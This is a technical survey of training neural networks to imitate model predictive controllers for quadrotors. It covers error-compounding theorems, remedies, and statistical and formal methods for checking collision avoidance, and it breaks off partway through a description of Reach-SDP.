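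A small case of their construction shows why. A system has two states, y and z, and y follows one of two rules:

- System A: y' = 1.4y + 0.6z + u
- System B: y' = −0.9y + 0.6z + u

A second command acts on z. Both systems settle down without control, and A does so because of how y and z interact. The expert for A uses u = −1.4y − 0.6z and the expert for B uses u = 0.9y − 0.6z, and each brings y to zero in one step. If every demonstration starts with y = 0, both experts command −0.6z and y stays at zero, so the two sets of demonstrations are identical.

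The learner copies −0.6z, but the data don't show how to respond when y is not zero. Near zero, a smooth network's response is roughly a·y for some number a. The closed loop is then y' = (1.4 + a)·y in system A and y' = (−0.9 + a)·y in system B. The two factors differ by 2.3, so whatever a is, at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. At that rate, an error of one millimetre exceeds one metre within 50 steps. The full proof adds a nonlinear part to the task that causes the network to make a small initial error in y.

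The error in operation of networks trained on a system of this type rose during training, while their error on held-out data fell. Random commands did better than every learned controller, because the system was stable and the effect of each random command faded.

How much of this applies to a copy of MPC depends mainly on the assumption that the learner does not know the dynamics. An engineer who copies a predictive controller has a model of them, f, because the expert plans with it. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knows f can avoid compounding errors by considering only networks that stabilise it, although the search may be slow. In the example with x' = 1.1x + u, anyone who knows the 1.1 can add the network's −0.05, get 1.05 and reject the network as unstable. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about judging a copy by its fit to demonstrations, and about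 any behaviour of the real drone that f leaves out.

A second theorem covers systems that are unstable without control, such as quadrotors. For these systems, the extra cost can grow like 2^H whatever the training method or controller. But the proof only covers flights of at most ½·e^(d/8) steps, where d is the number of state variables. That is two steps for the twelve-state quadrotor model, and a flight of 100 steps would need 43 state variables. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for all unstable systems, but it does not show that copies of quadrotor controllers must fail this way.

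### Two remedies

Later in 2025, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices prevent a copy's errors from growing exponentially, each under its own conditions.

With action chunking, the network outputs the next several commands and the robot carries them all out before the network looks at the state again. If the system is stable without control, a long enough chunk lets errors fade before the network can react to them and make them worse. The total error is then at most a constant times the training error, however long the task is. A fairly short chunk is enough, but the robot has to carry it out without feedback. Predicting several commands and using only the first, as MPC does, gives no such protection.

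A bare quadrotor tips over without feedback, so it does not meet the condition. Chunking ruined the performance of a simulated running robot that was also unstable without feedback. Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot arm can qualify if it takes position commands that a fast inner controller carries out. A drone whose autopilot tracks position commands might qualify for the same reason, but one whose network sets the rotor thrusts would not.

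For unstable systems, they analysed noise injection. They proved that the network's expected squared error over a flight is at most a constant times

(T / σ²) × training error

where σ is the size of the noise. Noise pushes the drone furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most training examples. The proof also calls for a mixture of noisy and calm flights, half of each in the theorem, because noisy flights alone drift away from the path that the expert normally takes. With the mixture, more noise is better, up to a limit set by how smooth the expert and the dynamics are.

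The result bounds an average, so it limits the chance of a collision only if the expert leaves a margin. Suppose the expected sum of squared deviations over a flight is 0.0001, with positions in metres, and the expert always stays ten centimetres outside the forbidden zone. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the copy ever strays ten centimetres from the expert's path is at most 0.0001/0.1², or 1%. If the expert flies along the edge of the zone, the bound gives no protection. The theorem also assumes a smooth expert, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MPC does not strictly meet this assumption.

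### Treating the error as a disturbance

The other approach is to change the expert. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, designed a predictive controller that tolerates errors in its own commands. It assumes that the system will follow

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π_MPC(x(t)) + d(t))

where d can be anything, as long as no component is larger than a chosen bound η. A network's command is always the expert's command plus some error. If the error never exceeds η, the network is just one of the disturbances that the expert was built to withstand, and it inherits the expert's guarantees.

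The argument has five premises:

1. Nearby runs can converge. Some feedback law shrinks a measure of the distance between two nearby runs by a fixed factor at every step. The proof uses this law, but the controller doesn't have to.
2. Command errors have a limited effect. An error d moves the next state by at most λ·|d|, for a known λ.
3. The bound η is small enough that one step's error leaves the state within the region where the feedback law from premise 1 works.
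4. The plan ends in a terminal set that has its own safe controller and enough room to absorb what remains of a disturbance by then.
5. The network's error is at most η in every state that the network visits.

The first four assumptions concern the system and the expert. If they hold, and the expert tightens its constraints by a specified amount that grows along the plan, then from any starting state with a valid plan, the system never breaks a constraint and settles in a small region around the target.

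The one-dimensional example shows how strict the fifth premise is. Under the expert, the state follows x' = 0.5x + d, where d is the error. If d is at most 0.01 in size, the state stays within 0.02 of zero, just as the tube kept the drone within 20 centimetres of its plan. With a copy whose error is at most 0.01 across that whole range, the state can't drift away. The failed copy met this limit only for states up to 0.018, and its error at 0.02 is 0.011.

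Hertneck and colleagues tried the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two states and one command, a coolant flow between 0 and 2. They chose an error tolerance of η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of that range. Even at this small tolerance, their formula shrinks the allowed range of states by about 27% at the last of the plan's 180 steps. An older robust design would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

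A drone that shrinks its free space this much may find no path through a gap that is physically wide enough. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover avoiding a ball-shaped obstacle, because it requires the constraints to form a convex region with flat sides.

### Testing the error bound

Nobody can measure the network's error in infinitely many states, so Hertneck and colleagues replaced the fifth premise with a statistical test. They drew random starting states and let the network control the simulated reactor from each one until it reached the terminal set. They computed the expert's command in every state the reactor visited, and a run passed only if the network's command never differed from it by more than η.

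Let μ be the true probability that a random run passes and m the fraction that passed among p independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

P(|m − μ| ≥ e) ≤ 2·exp(−2·p·e²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives 99% confidence that

μ ≥ m − √(ln(200) / (2p))

The test used p = 34,980 runs, of which 99.87% passed and about 45 failed. Subtracting the square-root term, √(5.298/69,960) or about 0.0087, from the pass rate of 0.9987 leaves 0.99. With 99% confidence, at least 99% of random starts therefore lead to a run that is stable and breaks no constraint.

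The number of runs does not depend on how many states the system has, which makes the test attractive for drones, but it does depend heavily on the required reliability. Even if every run passes, showing 99% reliability takes about 26,500 runs and showing 99.9% takes 2.65 million. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary here, and an exact binomial calculation on the reactor's results would support about 99.8% instead of 99%. The network also had to learn from 1.6 million expert solutions, and the whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

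The 45 failed runs exceeded η, so the proof no longer covers them, but they did not necessarily break a constraint. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) instead applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to whether each simulated run was stable and met its constraints. This removes the need for a robust expert, but a run that succeeds in simulation may become unsafe after the simulated period. Hertneck and colleagues' runs avoid this problem because they end in a set with a safe controller. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, traces several later methods to Hertneck and colleagues' test, including one that keeps adding training runs until the network passes.

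Either way, the guarantee covers a fraction of random starts under the model f. The reach-avoid property requires every start to succeed.

### Where the expert's command jumps

If the expert's command jumps from a 20-degree left roll to a 20-degree right roll at the centre line of a ball-shaped obstacle, a continuous network's error is at least 20 degrees somewhere close to that line. The fifth premise then requires η to be at least 20 degrees. If the drone's tilt limit is also 20 degrees, no choice of η works, because the expert has to reserve the whole limit for the network's errors and can plan only with a roll of zero.

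The statistical test may not reveal this. Suppose the starting positions span ten centimetres from left to right and the network changes from one roll to the other within a tenth of a millimetre. Only one start in a thousand falls in that band, so a test with 34,980 runs would have about 35 failures there, and the reactor's network passed with about 45. A more typical network changes more gradually, so its band would be wider and it would fail the test, but retraining can only make the band narrower.

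If the drone keeps its height and always moves forward, and both the network and the dynamics are continuous, then the drone's sideways position when it draws level with the ball changes continuously with its starting position. So if it passes on the left from one start and on the right from another, some start in between leads it to the exact centre of the ball. The range of starts that lead to a collision may be so narrow that none of a million random trials starts there, so the network could avoid the ball in every trial and still fail the reach-avoid property.

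A designer can remove the jump by having the expert always pass on the same side of the ball. The expert's command can then vary continuously, but the detour is longer from some starting points. To satisfy the convexity condition as well, the designer would have to split the flight into legs, for instance with a waypoint beside the ball.

### Smoothed experts

Even without obstacles, constraints keep an MPC expert's command from being smooth. For a linear system with flat-sided convex limits, the command is continuous and piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a constraint starts or stops being active. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) counted 261 linear pieces for a system with only two states. They warn that a copy can become unstable if it misses the change from one piece to the next.

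Randomised smoothing can round off the kinks by replacing the expert's command in each state with its average over random nearby states, but this can make the controller unstable. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example x' = 2x + u, with an expert that commands −2x, limited to between −1 and 1. Near zero, the system is stable only if the command changes by more than 1 for each unit of x. Averaging includes states where the expert's command is at its limit and no longer changes, so the smoothed command changes less with x. With normally distributed noise, the smoothed controller becomes unstable once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.74.

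Their alternative, barrier MPC, smooths the optimisation problem. It replaces each constraint h ≥ 0 with a penalty of −γ·log(h) in the cost. The penalty grows without limit as the plan approaches the constraint boundary, which keeps the plan strictly inside. A larger γ gives a smoother controller, and its plan differs from the original MPC's by at most a constant times √γ.

They prove that the errors of a copy of this expert need not compound. Suppose that a disturbance of size d in the expert's commands never moves the state by more than G·d. Suppose also that, along the expert's own runs, the copy's commands differ from the expert's by at most e, and the slopes of the two controllers differ by at most 1/(4G). If e is small enough and the copy is smooth too, then with high probability over the starting state, the copy stays within 8·G·e of the expert's path at every step.

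The failed one-dimensional copy violates the condition on slopes. Its expert has G = 2, so the slopes may differ by at most 0.125, but they differ by 0.55. Comparing slopes as well as commands would have exposed this fault, which could not be seen from the size of the error.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested copies trained on 20 or 50 demonstrations on that two-state system, which has a position and a velocity with limits on both. Copies of barrier MPC followed their expert much more closely than copies of an equally smooth, randomly smoothed expert followed theirs. Barrier MPC also became easier to copy as it was smoothed more.

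These results cover linear systems with convex constraints, and the researchers leave nonlinear MPC to future work. A logarithmic penalty around a ball would keep the expert farther from it, but the routes to the left and right would still be separate minima, and the expert would still jump between them.

### Judging a command by its consequences

Squared error treats a two-degree error towards the ball and a two-degree error away from it as equally bad. Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss*, proposed to train the network on the cost of its errors instead. Let q(x, u) be the lowest cost of any plan that starts in state x with u as its first command. The loss is then

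q(x, π(x)) − q(x, π_MPC(x))

The solver fixes the network's command as the first move, optimises the rest of the plan, and compares the plan's objective value with that of the expert's best plan. The difference is never negative, and if the expert's best first command is unique, the difference is zero only when the network outputs that command.

On a nonlinear system with constraints, networks trained this way broke the constraints much less often than behaviour-cloned ones, at a similar or lower control cost. Every new command the network tries during training needs another optimisation, so Ghezzi and colleagues also derived an approximation that takes less computation. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has since used the exact version to train a network that steers a car, and combined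 it with a stability certificate.

Older theory supports this loss. In proving their bound for DAgger, Ross and colleagues write the copy's total extra cost as the sum of such differences over the states the copy visits. Training on these differences therefore targets the total extra cost, provided that the training states include those the copy visits. For MPC, the differences add up to the extra cost only approximately, because the planning horizon moves forward with the drone.

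It also handles a tie between left and right better than squared error does. If both routes are equally good, either command has zero loss and flying straight on has a higher loss, so the average of the two commands is no longer the best answer.

But the penalty for hesitating can be very small, because the calculation assumes that the expert takes over after one step. With a roll limit of 20 degrees and no braking, a drone at 5 m/s must start to swerve by the time it is a little over three metres from the centre of a ball that it has to clear by 0.7 metres. At five metres, flying straight for another tenth of a second adds almost no penalty. A network that hesitates at every step therefore receives only a small penalty each time until it is too late to swerve.

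The loss also measures performance on the control objective rather than safety. Vu and colleagues' expert penalizes leaving the permitted range of states but doesn't forbid it, so a network can achieve a low loss and still stray slightly outside. That may be acceptable for a car in the middle of its lane, but not for a drone whose best path runs along the edge of an obstacle's forbidden zone.

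## Obstacle avoidance in simulation and in flight

The theorems about imitation errors assume that the network receives the drone's exact state. A drone in a forest doesn't have this information, and it must detect trees it has no map of using a camera or a few distance sensors. Most trials of obstacle avoidance therefore use networks that turn sensor readings directly into commands, and evaluate them by counting crashes instead of bounding errors.

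### Learning from a better-informed expert

A predictive controller needs the positions of the drone and the obstacles. Estimating these from sensor readings during flight is slow and error-prone, but during training a simulator or a room with motion-capture cameras can supply them. In privileged learning, the predictive controller plans with the exact state, and the network learns to give the same command from the drone's own sensor readings in that state. After training, the network needs only the sensor readings.

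In *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search* (2015), Zhang, Kahn and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a simulated quadrotor around cylinders. The network received 30 laser distance readings from a half circle in front of the drone, each with a range of five metres. It also received the drone's velocity, orientation and rotation rates, but not its position. It output the four rotor speeds.

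Their expert also adapted to the network. Its objective penalized commands that the current network would be unlikely to give, so the expert flew the drone through states that the network was likely to reach. DAgger has the same aim, but it lets a partly trained network control the drone, which this method never did.

After training on a single cylinder, the network flew through a forest of them, spaced five metres apart on average. Over 20 test flights, it flew for an average of 53 seconds before crashing. A version trained without MPC, using controllers computed in advance, averaged 57 seconds. MPC helped when the expert's model was wrong. With a drone 3% heavier than the model assumed, the averages were 34 seconds with MPC and 11 without. With an 8% error in the speed of two rotors, the version without MPC crashed more than 40 times during training, while the MPC version never crashed.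 The MPC-trained network then flew for 96 seconds, much longer than the one trained with a perfect model, so the results probably depend a good deal on the luck of a single training run.

The successor to this method, which Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe in *PLATO*, solves two optimisation problems at every step. The drone carries out the command that minimises

cost of the plan + λ · (difference from the network's command)

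and the dataset records the command that minimises the cost of the plan alone. With λ = 0, this is behaviour cloning. As λ grows, it approaches DAgger.

The test courses were a winding canyon, flown at 6 m/s, and a forest with trees 2.5 metres apart on average, flown at 2 m/s. The researchers trained ten networks with each method and flew each network 20 times, so each result is based on 200 simulated flights. PLATO's networks flew at least as long before crashing as those trained with other methods. During training, PLATO averaged less than one crash per two minutes of flight, about the same as plain MPC, while DAgger crashed far more often once the network did most of the flying.

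In both projects, the expert's objective penalized coming close to an obstacle, but no constraint forbade a collision. Even a network that imitated the expert perfectly would therefore have no guarantee of avoiding collisions.

Better information can also make an expert harder to copy. Suppose a second tree is hidden behind the first. The expert passes the first tree on the side that also clears the second, but the network gets the same laser readings whichever side that is. The labels then contradict each other, and a network trained on squared error averages them. But a network can sometimes do better with less information. Kahn and colleagues also trained a network on the exact state and a local map of the obstacles, and it did much worse than the one trained on raw sensor readings, because the right command was a more complicated function of the state and map.

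### Putting the training data where the risk is

*Deep Learning Quadcopter Control via Risk-Aware Active Learning* (Andersson, Wzorek and Doherty, 2017) describes a network trained to imitate a predictive controller. In simulation, a drone collected packages in a small warehouse while people wandered about, ignoring it. The expert controller had to keep a minimum distance from each person, plus a margin for unpredictable movement. The network received the drone's state and every person's position and velocity, and output two target tilt angles.

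Squared error gives a mistake in open space the same weight as a mistake next to a person. The researchers corrected for this by resampling the data. They added a little noise to the states and kept every example within a metre of a person, but only one in ten of the others. The table gives the simulation results. The one-person case lasted 20 minutes.

| Controller | Collisions with one person present | Collisions with three people present | Time to reach a package with three people present |
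|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0 | 0 | 4.63 s |
| Behaviour cloning | 9 | 49 | 4.63 s |
| DAgger | 0 | 9 | 5.08 s |
| Risk-aware resampling | 0 | 0 | 5.48 s |

The cloned network was as quick as the expert but flew almost exactly through the middle of one simulated person. The risk-aware network had no collisions and took 18% longer than the expert, which is a reasonable trade-off.

Andersson and colleagues then ran a network on the microcontroller of a Crazyflie drone. Their network for three people has about 328,000 weights, too many for the chip's 192 kilobytes of working memory, so they flew one with about 3,100 weights that handled one person. That network is not in the table. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions. When a person repeatedly walked towards the drone, it moved aside and stayed at least 0.8 metres away. The researchers report no collisions but don't say how many flights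 they made.

### Training on a real drone

Stevšić, Nägeli and colleagues (2019) collected the training data for *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors* with a real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2. Their expert was a predictive controller that did not avoid obstacles by itself. It followed 12 short example paths that the researchers had drawn, some of which swerved around a cylinder. The network received 40 laser readings, the drone's velocity and its distance from the intended route, and learned to associate a nearby cylinder with a swerve.

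The choice of expert greatly affected how far the network flew. Ordinary MPC follows a timetable, so a drone that is late at some point on the path has to speed up there, while a drone that is on time does not. The network isn't given the time, so its training examples contain contradictory commands for the same situation. The researchers instead used model predictive contouring control, which stays close to the path and makes progress along it at no fixed pace. On a simulated 200-metre course with an obstacle roughly every three metres, the network that copied this controller flew 183 metres on average, compared with 42 metres for a network that copied a controller with a timetable.

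To collect examples of recovery, the drone partly followed the half-trained network while the predictive controller pulled it back towards the example path. Without this pull, the drone collided during training. If the pull was too weak or too strong, the drone collided in tests when flown by the finished network.

The real drone flew a circular route with three obstacles on it and completed the course every time without a collision. The researchers again did not report the number of flights. They also computed artificial laser readings from motion-capture positions, so these flights did not test the network against sensor noise.

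The network failed under some simulated conditions. Flights became much shorter when obstacles were about two metres apart. When the cylindrical obstacles were 50% wider than in training, the network began to output invalid numbers. An obstacle crossing the route at 0.7 m/s caused a collision. Stevšić and colleagues wrote that the nature of neural networks rules out formal guarantees, but researchers have since proved some.

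### Good copies that avoid nothing

*DeepControl*, by Varshney, Nagar and Saha, is one of two well-known flight projects that successfully copied a model predictive controller (MPC) but had no obstacles. It trained a network on about 100,000 simulated examples and flew it on a 1.45-kilogram quadrotor along squares, figure-eights and sudden steps. The network's tracking cost was 9% to 15% higher than the MPC's. It used 3% to 4% of a processor core, against 25% to 33% for the MPC, and the quadrotor flew 9% to 12.5% longer on one battery.

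Part of that gain came from smoother commands. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the network outputs roughly the mean of the commands MPC gives in similar states. This averaging saves energy on a figure-eight, but it makes the drone hit a ball that the expert sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right, because the mean of those commands points straight ahead.

In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a network to fly a quadrotor through loops, barrel rolls and flips with accelerations of up to 3g. The network imitated a model predictive controller (MPC) that was given the drone's exact state. Its own inputs were inertial measurements, the planned manoeuvre, and points tracked from one camera image to the next, and its outputs were thrust and rotation rates. The researchers trained it with DAgger entirely in simulation, then flew it on a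 real drone without further training or external cameras. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023), a later summary of the work, attributes this transfer to the use of processed measurements, which differ less between simulation and reality than raw images do. The flights are strong evidence that a network can copy MPC using onboard sensors, but the drone followed a given path through empty air, and some of the same researchers later called such controllers "essentially blind to obstacles".

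### Flights around real obstacles

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues flew a quadrotor through forests, ruins and a hangar. They trained its neural network to imitate a planner rather than a predictive controller. The planner used a complete 3D map of the simulated surroundings to sample many short collision-free paths, including ones on both sides of an obstacle. The researchers kept the paths short so that the network could predict them from the drone's camera view.

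The network took depth images and inertial measurements as input. It produced several candidate paths, each with an estimated cost, and training adjusted the candidate closest to each of the expert's paths. One candidate could therefore learn to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, which avoided averaging the two. The drone then followed the candidate with the lowest estimated cost.

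The researchers flew the drone 56 times in the real world. In forests and snowy mountains, it never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s. It completed eight of its ten flights at 7 m/s and 60% of those at 10 m/s. Both crashes at 7 m/s happened because the drone was turning fast and an obstacle came into view too late. Around buildings and wreckage, it made 19 flights at up to 7 m/s without crashing, and it passed through a gap of about 80 centimetres in all six attempts.

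A more recent trial with an MPC expert and much poorer sensors had a lower success rate. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) trained a network for a Crazyflie with eight distance sensors and an estimate of its horizontal velocity. Their method replaces the random errors of ordinary noise injection with targeted ones. At each step of the expert's simulated flight, a second predictive controller searches for the error that would bring the drone closest to a collision, and the simulator applies it. In a separate test with a simulated walking robot, the targeted errors improved safety but random noise did not.

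In simulated flights from 100 evenly spaced starting points, the network flew safely 73% of the time, and a network trained by behaviour cloning did so 41% of the time. In a real copy of the same obstacle course, the network completed nine of 12 flights without a collision and the cloned network completed three. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time. The cloned network's characteristic fault was to back away from an obstacle and then keep flying backwards even when the way ahead was clear. Its training data contained few examples of backward flight.

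Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop in the cloned network's success rate, from 41% in simulation to 25% in flight, to differences between simulation and reality. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, since a network with a true success rate of 41% would succeed in three or fewer of 12 flights about one time in five. When they restarted the simulator from the state just before a real crash, the same network avoided the obstacle, which is better evidence.

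*An End-to-end Flight Control Network for High-speed UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2026) describes a network that copies a better-informed planner. The network uses depth images and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole frames. It outputs only a horizontal direction, and the drone flies that way at a preset speed. This makes the network easier to train, but it can't brake or climb to avoid a collision.

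### Fast flights that are not evidence about imitation

Victories over human racers are the most famous results in autonomous drone flight, and they reveal little about how often a drone hits an obstacle it has not met before, because a race measures speed through a series of gates. In November 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in Abu Dhabi (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). A drone from the University of Zurich had already beaten humans in a laboratory. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) also classifies the racing results that surpassed human experts as reinforcement learning, which does not need an expert controller to copy.

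Several recent controllers outside racing were trained by methods other than imitating MPC. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a drone that flies upside down through a moving gate. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a drone flying more than 35 metres through forest at an average of 7 m/s. *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) trained a network by differentiating through simulated physics and cut the collision rate by 65% relative to earlier methods. These results show that a small network can steer a quadrotor through clutter, but not that training it to copy MPC is a reliable way to get such a network.

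### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a drone crashes with probability p on each flight, independently of the others. The chance of n flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 clean flights, the crash rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean flights. This calculation still needs far fewer flights than Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence, 459 clean runs are enough to show a success rate of at least 99%.

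*Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 real flights, covering 589 metres, without a collision. That few flights could still be consistent with a crash rate of up to 14%. In simulation, the same network failed in 14% of its flights, partly because it got stuck in mazes. Loquercio and colleagues' 19 crash-free flights around buildings are consistent with a crash rate of up to 15%, and their eight successes out of ten at 7 m/s are consistent with a failure rate of up to 51%.

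The rule also works with time instead of number of flights, if collisions occur independently and at a steady rate. The risk-aware network ran for 20 minutes with one simulated person and had no collisions, which is compatible with an average of one collision every seven minutes.

Test runs are often not clearly independent of one another. Twelve flights through one arrangement of obstacles are weak evidence about other arrangements, however carefully the researchers space the starting points. Azad and colleagues flew each of their networks 2,304 times in simulation, in 18 scenarios that they had kept out of training. If crashes depend mainly on the scenario, the effective sample size is closer to 18 than to 2,304. Using test results to choose a network causes a similar problem, because the same results then give a biased estimate of its failure rate. Hsiao and colleagues reasonably chose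 the network for their insect-sized robot this way, by comparing candidates in simulated disturbances.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. The reinforcement-learning drone that flew through the forest at 7 m/s avoided an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s in all ten real flights, but it succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles. Changing the drone can matter as much as changing the obstacles. In *Safety Meets Speed*, raising a simulated quadrotor's mass from 1 to 1.2 kilograms made the network-based controller deviate and wobble noticeably on a course it had followed well before.

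### Searching for a failure

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare crashes. Falsification uses the outcome of each simulated flight to choose a worse starting state for the next one. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles*, applied it to networks that copy MPC. Their simulated quadrotor had to stay inside a corridor around a given path until it reached a target region, and their search goes as follows:

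1. Pick a random start in X₀ and simulate the flight.
2. Find the step j at which the drone comes closest to leaving the safe set.
3. Calculate how the state at step j would change if the start changed slightly.
4. Move the start a small distance in the direction that brings the drone closer to the boundary, without leaving X₀.
5. Simulate again. After a failure or a fixed number of moves, begin again from a new random start.

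The third step uses the chain rule. If K(j) is the matrix of rates of change of x(j) with respect to x(0), then K(0) is the identity matrix and

K(j+1) = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) · K(j)

where the derivatives are those at step j. The last factor in the brackets, ∂π/∂x, comes from differentiating the network layer by layer, as training software already does for its weights.

Suppose a drone clears the forbidden zone around a ball by two centimetres, and each centimetre its starting position moves to the right reduces that clearance by 0.8 centimetres. Starting three centimetres further right should then put the drone four millimetres inside the zone. This is only a linear prediction, so the next simulation has to confirm it.

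Clavière and colleagues tested the search on ten quadrotor networks from various stages of training. In each network, it found between 7 and 47 failing flights in about two minutes. Simulating flights from 250 random starts took about as long and found no failures in any of the ten. By the 3/n rule, 250 flights without a failure limit the failure rate to 1.2%. The simulations may have missed the failing starts because they fill a very small part of X₀, but those starts still violate the reach-avoid property.

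One failing flight disproves the property for the model f, and anyone can check it by running the simulation again. This requires no confidence level or assumption about how often each start occurs, but it doesn't estimate how often the drone would crash. The search can also find only failures that occur in the model. A search in Qiu and colleagues' simulator could easily miss the real crash that they could not reproduce there.

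A gradient search that finds no failures proves much less. It can end at a start where every small change makes the flight safer, even though a worse start exists elsewhere. For one of the car networks in the same study, the gradient search found no failures, while random sampling found two and a coarse grid found one. The 3/n rule does not apply either, because the starts the search tries are not independent random draws.

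Gradients are hard to use for finding collisions near the switch between passing left and passing right. If the network switches sides within a tenth of a millimetre, the gradient at a start outside that narrow band gives almost no sign of it. Bisection works better. It begins with one start from which the drone passes the ball on the left and another from which it passes on the right, and simulates the start halfway between them. Unless the drone collides, the halfway start replaces whichever of the two had the same outcome, and the process repeats. Ten simulations narrow a range of ten centimetres to a tenth of a millimetre. If the drone keeps its height and always moves forward, continuity guarantees that some start in the remaining range leads to a collision.

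### Training on the failures

Falsification can also supply training data. Clavière and colleagues ran MPC on the states along each failing flight, picked those where its command differed clearly from the network's, and added them to the dataset with MPC's commands as labels. They kept the old examples so that the network would keep performing well where it already did, then retrained it and searched for failures again. This is DAgger restricted to failing flights. For the quadrotor, they began with 100 examples and added 50 per round.

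The procedure stopped when a search found no failure, which happened within five rounds in 24 of 25 quadrotor tasks, with networks of at most 20 neurons per layer. In the remaining task, the search was still finding failures after 25 rounds. The labels were not guaranteed to be safe, because the predictive controller aimed for a point further along the path and ignored the corridor's walls. The researchers tuned the controller's cost function by trial and error until the quadrotor stayed inside the corridor.

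Finding no failures at the end of this process is also weaker evidence of safety than the same result for a network trained another way, because each round removes the failures that this search is good at finding and may leave others. A different search method would be a fairer test, though it might also find none. Clavière and colleagues did not prove that the finished networks are safe and left that to future work.

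## Proofs of safe flight on a simplified quadrotor model

A failing flight may exist even if a search finds none. To cover every start in X₀, a proof works with sets of states instead of single flights. It encloses all the states the drone could be in after one time step, then all the states the drone could reach from those in the next step, and so on up to the time limit. If none of these enclosures touches the unsafe set and the last one lies inside the goal, the reach-avoid property holds. The standard test case is a small network that imitates MPC on the linear form of the six-state quadrotor model.

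### One step by hand

The network can turn the set of starting states into a reachable set with a huge number of faces, so a proof encloses the reachable set in a simpler outer approximation, such as a box. If the box misses the obstacle, so does every state the drone can reach. If the box overlaps the obstacle, the overlap may contain only states that the drone can never reach. A failed proof therefore doesn't establish whether the controller is safe, while a flight that hits the obstacle shows that it is not.

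Take a drone that flies along a line towards a wall, with position p in metres, speed v in metres per second and time steps of 0.1 seconds:

p' = p + 0.1v

v' = v + 0.1u

u = −2·max(0, p + v − 3.5)

The last line is a network with a single ReLU, the most common type of unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network starts to brake when p + v exceeds 3.5. Suppose p starts between 3.0 and 3.1 and v between 0.9 and 1.0.

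The next position lies between 3.0 + 0.09 = 3.09 and 3.1 + 0.10 = 3.20. The simplest way to enclose the next speed is interval arithmetic, which bounds one quantity after another. The unit's input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the command u lies between −1.2 and −0.8, and the next speed v' lies between 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78 and 1.0 − 0.08 = 0.92.

The upper figure combines the highest speed with the weakest braking, and no start has both, because the network brakes harder when the drone flies faster. Keeping track of how u depends on p and v removes this error. The unit's input is positive throughout the starting box, so the formula for u becomes linear and

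v' = 0.8v − 0.2p + 0.7

This has an exact range of [0.80, 0.90], with its minimum at v = 0.9 and p = 3.1 and its maximum at v = 1.0 and p = 3.0.

### How slack accumulates

The true set is unknown, so the second step has to start from the enclosure, including any slack from the first step. The table shows the example over half a second.

| Method | Width of speed range after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | Furthest position after 5 steps |
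|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.140 | 0.253 | 0.432 | 3.528 m |
| Tracking how u depends on the state, with a new box at each step | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.117 | 3.503 m |
| Exact | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.084 | 3.485 m |

With interval arithmetic, the range of speeds grows more than fourfold, although the drones' actual speeds move closer together. Tracking is exact for one step but not for five, because a box fits the reachable set badly. After the first step, the box contains the state p = 3.20, v = 0.90. No drone can be in that state, because a drone at 3.20 must have started at p = 3.1 and v = 1.0 and now flies at 0.88. The second step still has to include it. This is the wrapping effect, and it occurs with any shape that does not match the true set.

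If the forbidden zone begins at 3.51 metres, tracking proves that the drone stays out of it for five steps, but interval arithmetic does not. If the zone begins at 3.50 metres, neither method proves this, although no drone gets past 3.485 metres.

### Reach-SDP: a proof made of weights

Hu and colleagues published Reach-SDP in 2020, together with the quadrotor test that later papers have reused. The method replaces the network with inequalities that its units always satisfy. A ReLU with input s and output y satisfies

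y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y² = s·y

The last condition is the same as y·(y − s) = 0, so y equals either 0 or s. Every pair of units i and j also satisfies

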